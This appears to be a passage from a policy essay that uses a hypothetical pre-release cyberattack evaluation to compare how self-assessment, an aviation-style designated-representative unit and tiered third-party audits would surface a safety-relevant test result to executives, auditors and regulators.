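Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model in a week. Its draft assessment says that the model gives little help with cyberattacks, because it succeeded in only 1 of 20 simulated attacks. An evaluator at the company repeats the test with better software tools, and the model succeeds in 12 of 20. Like the ten-second simulator test at Boeing, the new result contradicts an assumption the safety case depends on, so it matters who learns of it.

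Under self-assessment in California, the evaluator tells a team leader, who may tell the executives deciding on the release. The executives could delay the release, add safeguards, or decide that few attackers would have such good tools and go ahead. If they left the second test out of the published summary, they could argue that they did so reasonably and in good faith. They would not have to report the test result as a critical safety incident, because it has caused no harm.

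The evaluator can go to the Attorney General, but might not be sure that 12 simulated attacks show a danger serious enough for the law's protection to apply. If they stay silent, officials probably won't learn of the result before the release. If an outside contractor had run the test, the Act's special protections would not apply.

Now suppose the developer has an ODA-like unit with the 2020 protections, and the evaluator belongs to it. A government agency must approve the model and requires tests with the best available tools. Neither the company nor the agency may forbid the evaluator to call the agency. A government adviser talks to the evaluator regularly and might ask about recent tests. The company must also disclose safety-critical information when it applies for approval. If it withholds that information, the evaluator can still refuse to find that the model complies, which would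 at least force a discussion.

The protections have gaps, however. The U.S. Code forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with ARs, and an individual supervisor can face a civil penalty. But it defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, or as giving the AR conflicting duties. A manager who mentions that everyone's bonus depends on the release might not meet that definition. An AR who does suffer interference must report it to an office in the company, which investigates and then informs the agency.

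The evaluator also has to be in the unit. The right to contact the agency would not cover an ordinary engineer who ran the second test, so the agency might depend on someone in the unit hearing about the result and choosing to pass it on. Boeing's ARs did not pass on the result of the simulator test.

The outcome of a third-party audit depends heavily on its level. A level 1 auditor has access to the model and may discover its abilities independently, if the auditor happens to use tools as good as the company's. Otherwise the auditor relies on what the company says. If the audit has recently finished, it may not occur to anyone to reopen it.

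A level 2 auditor has a better chance of learning about the second test. Suppose 100 employees work on evaluations, four of them know about the test, and the auditor interviews ten people at random. The chance of interviewing at least one of the four is about 35 percent, and that person would still have to mention the result. The auditor might also find it in a sample of test logs. A level 3 auditor would have continuous access to records and should see the result soon after the test, if somebody is watching for such results.

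The auditor then tells the company's board and senior executives, and perhaps a regulator if the law or the contract allows it. The public might get only a summary. This is still much better than the result staying with one team, because executives would find it harder to ignore a finding that outsiders know about. A rule requiring the developer to give the auditor every new result that contradicts its safety case would help more, because the auditor would no longer have to interview the right person to learn of it.

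An auditor cannot stop a release unless a law or contract provides for it, whereas the agency in an ODA-like arrangement can refuse approval. For an unfavorable audit to delay a release, a government would have to require a satisfactory audit before release or give a regulator the power to intervene when it receives an unfavorable one.
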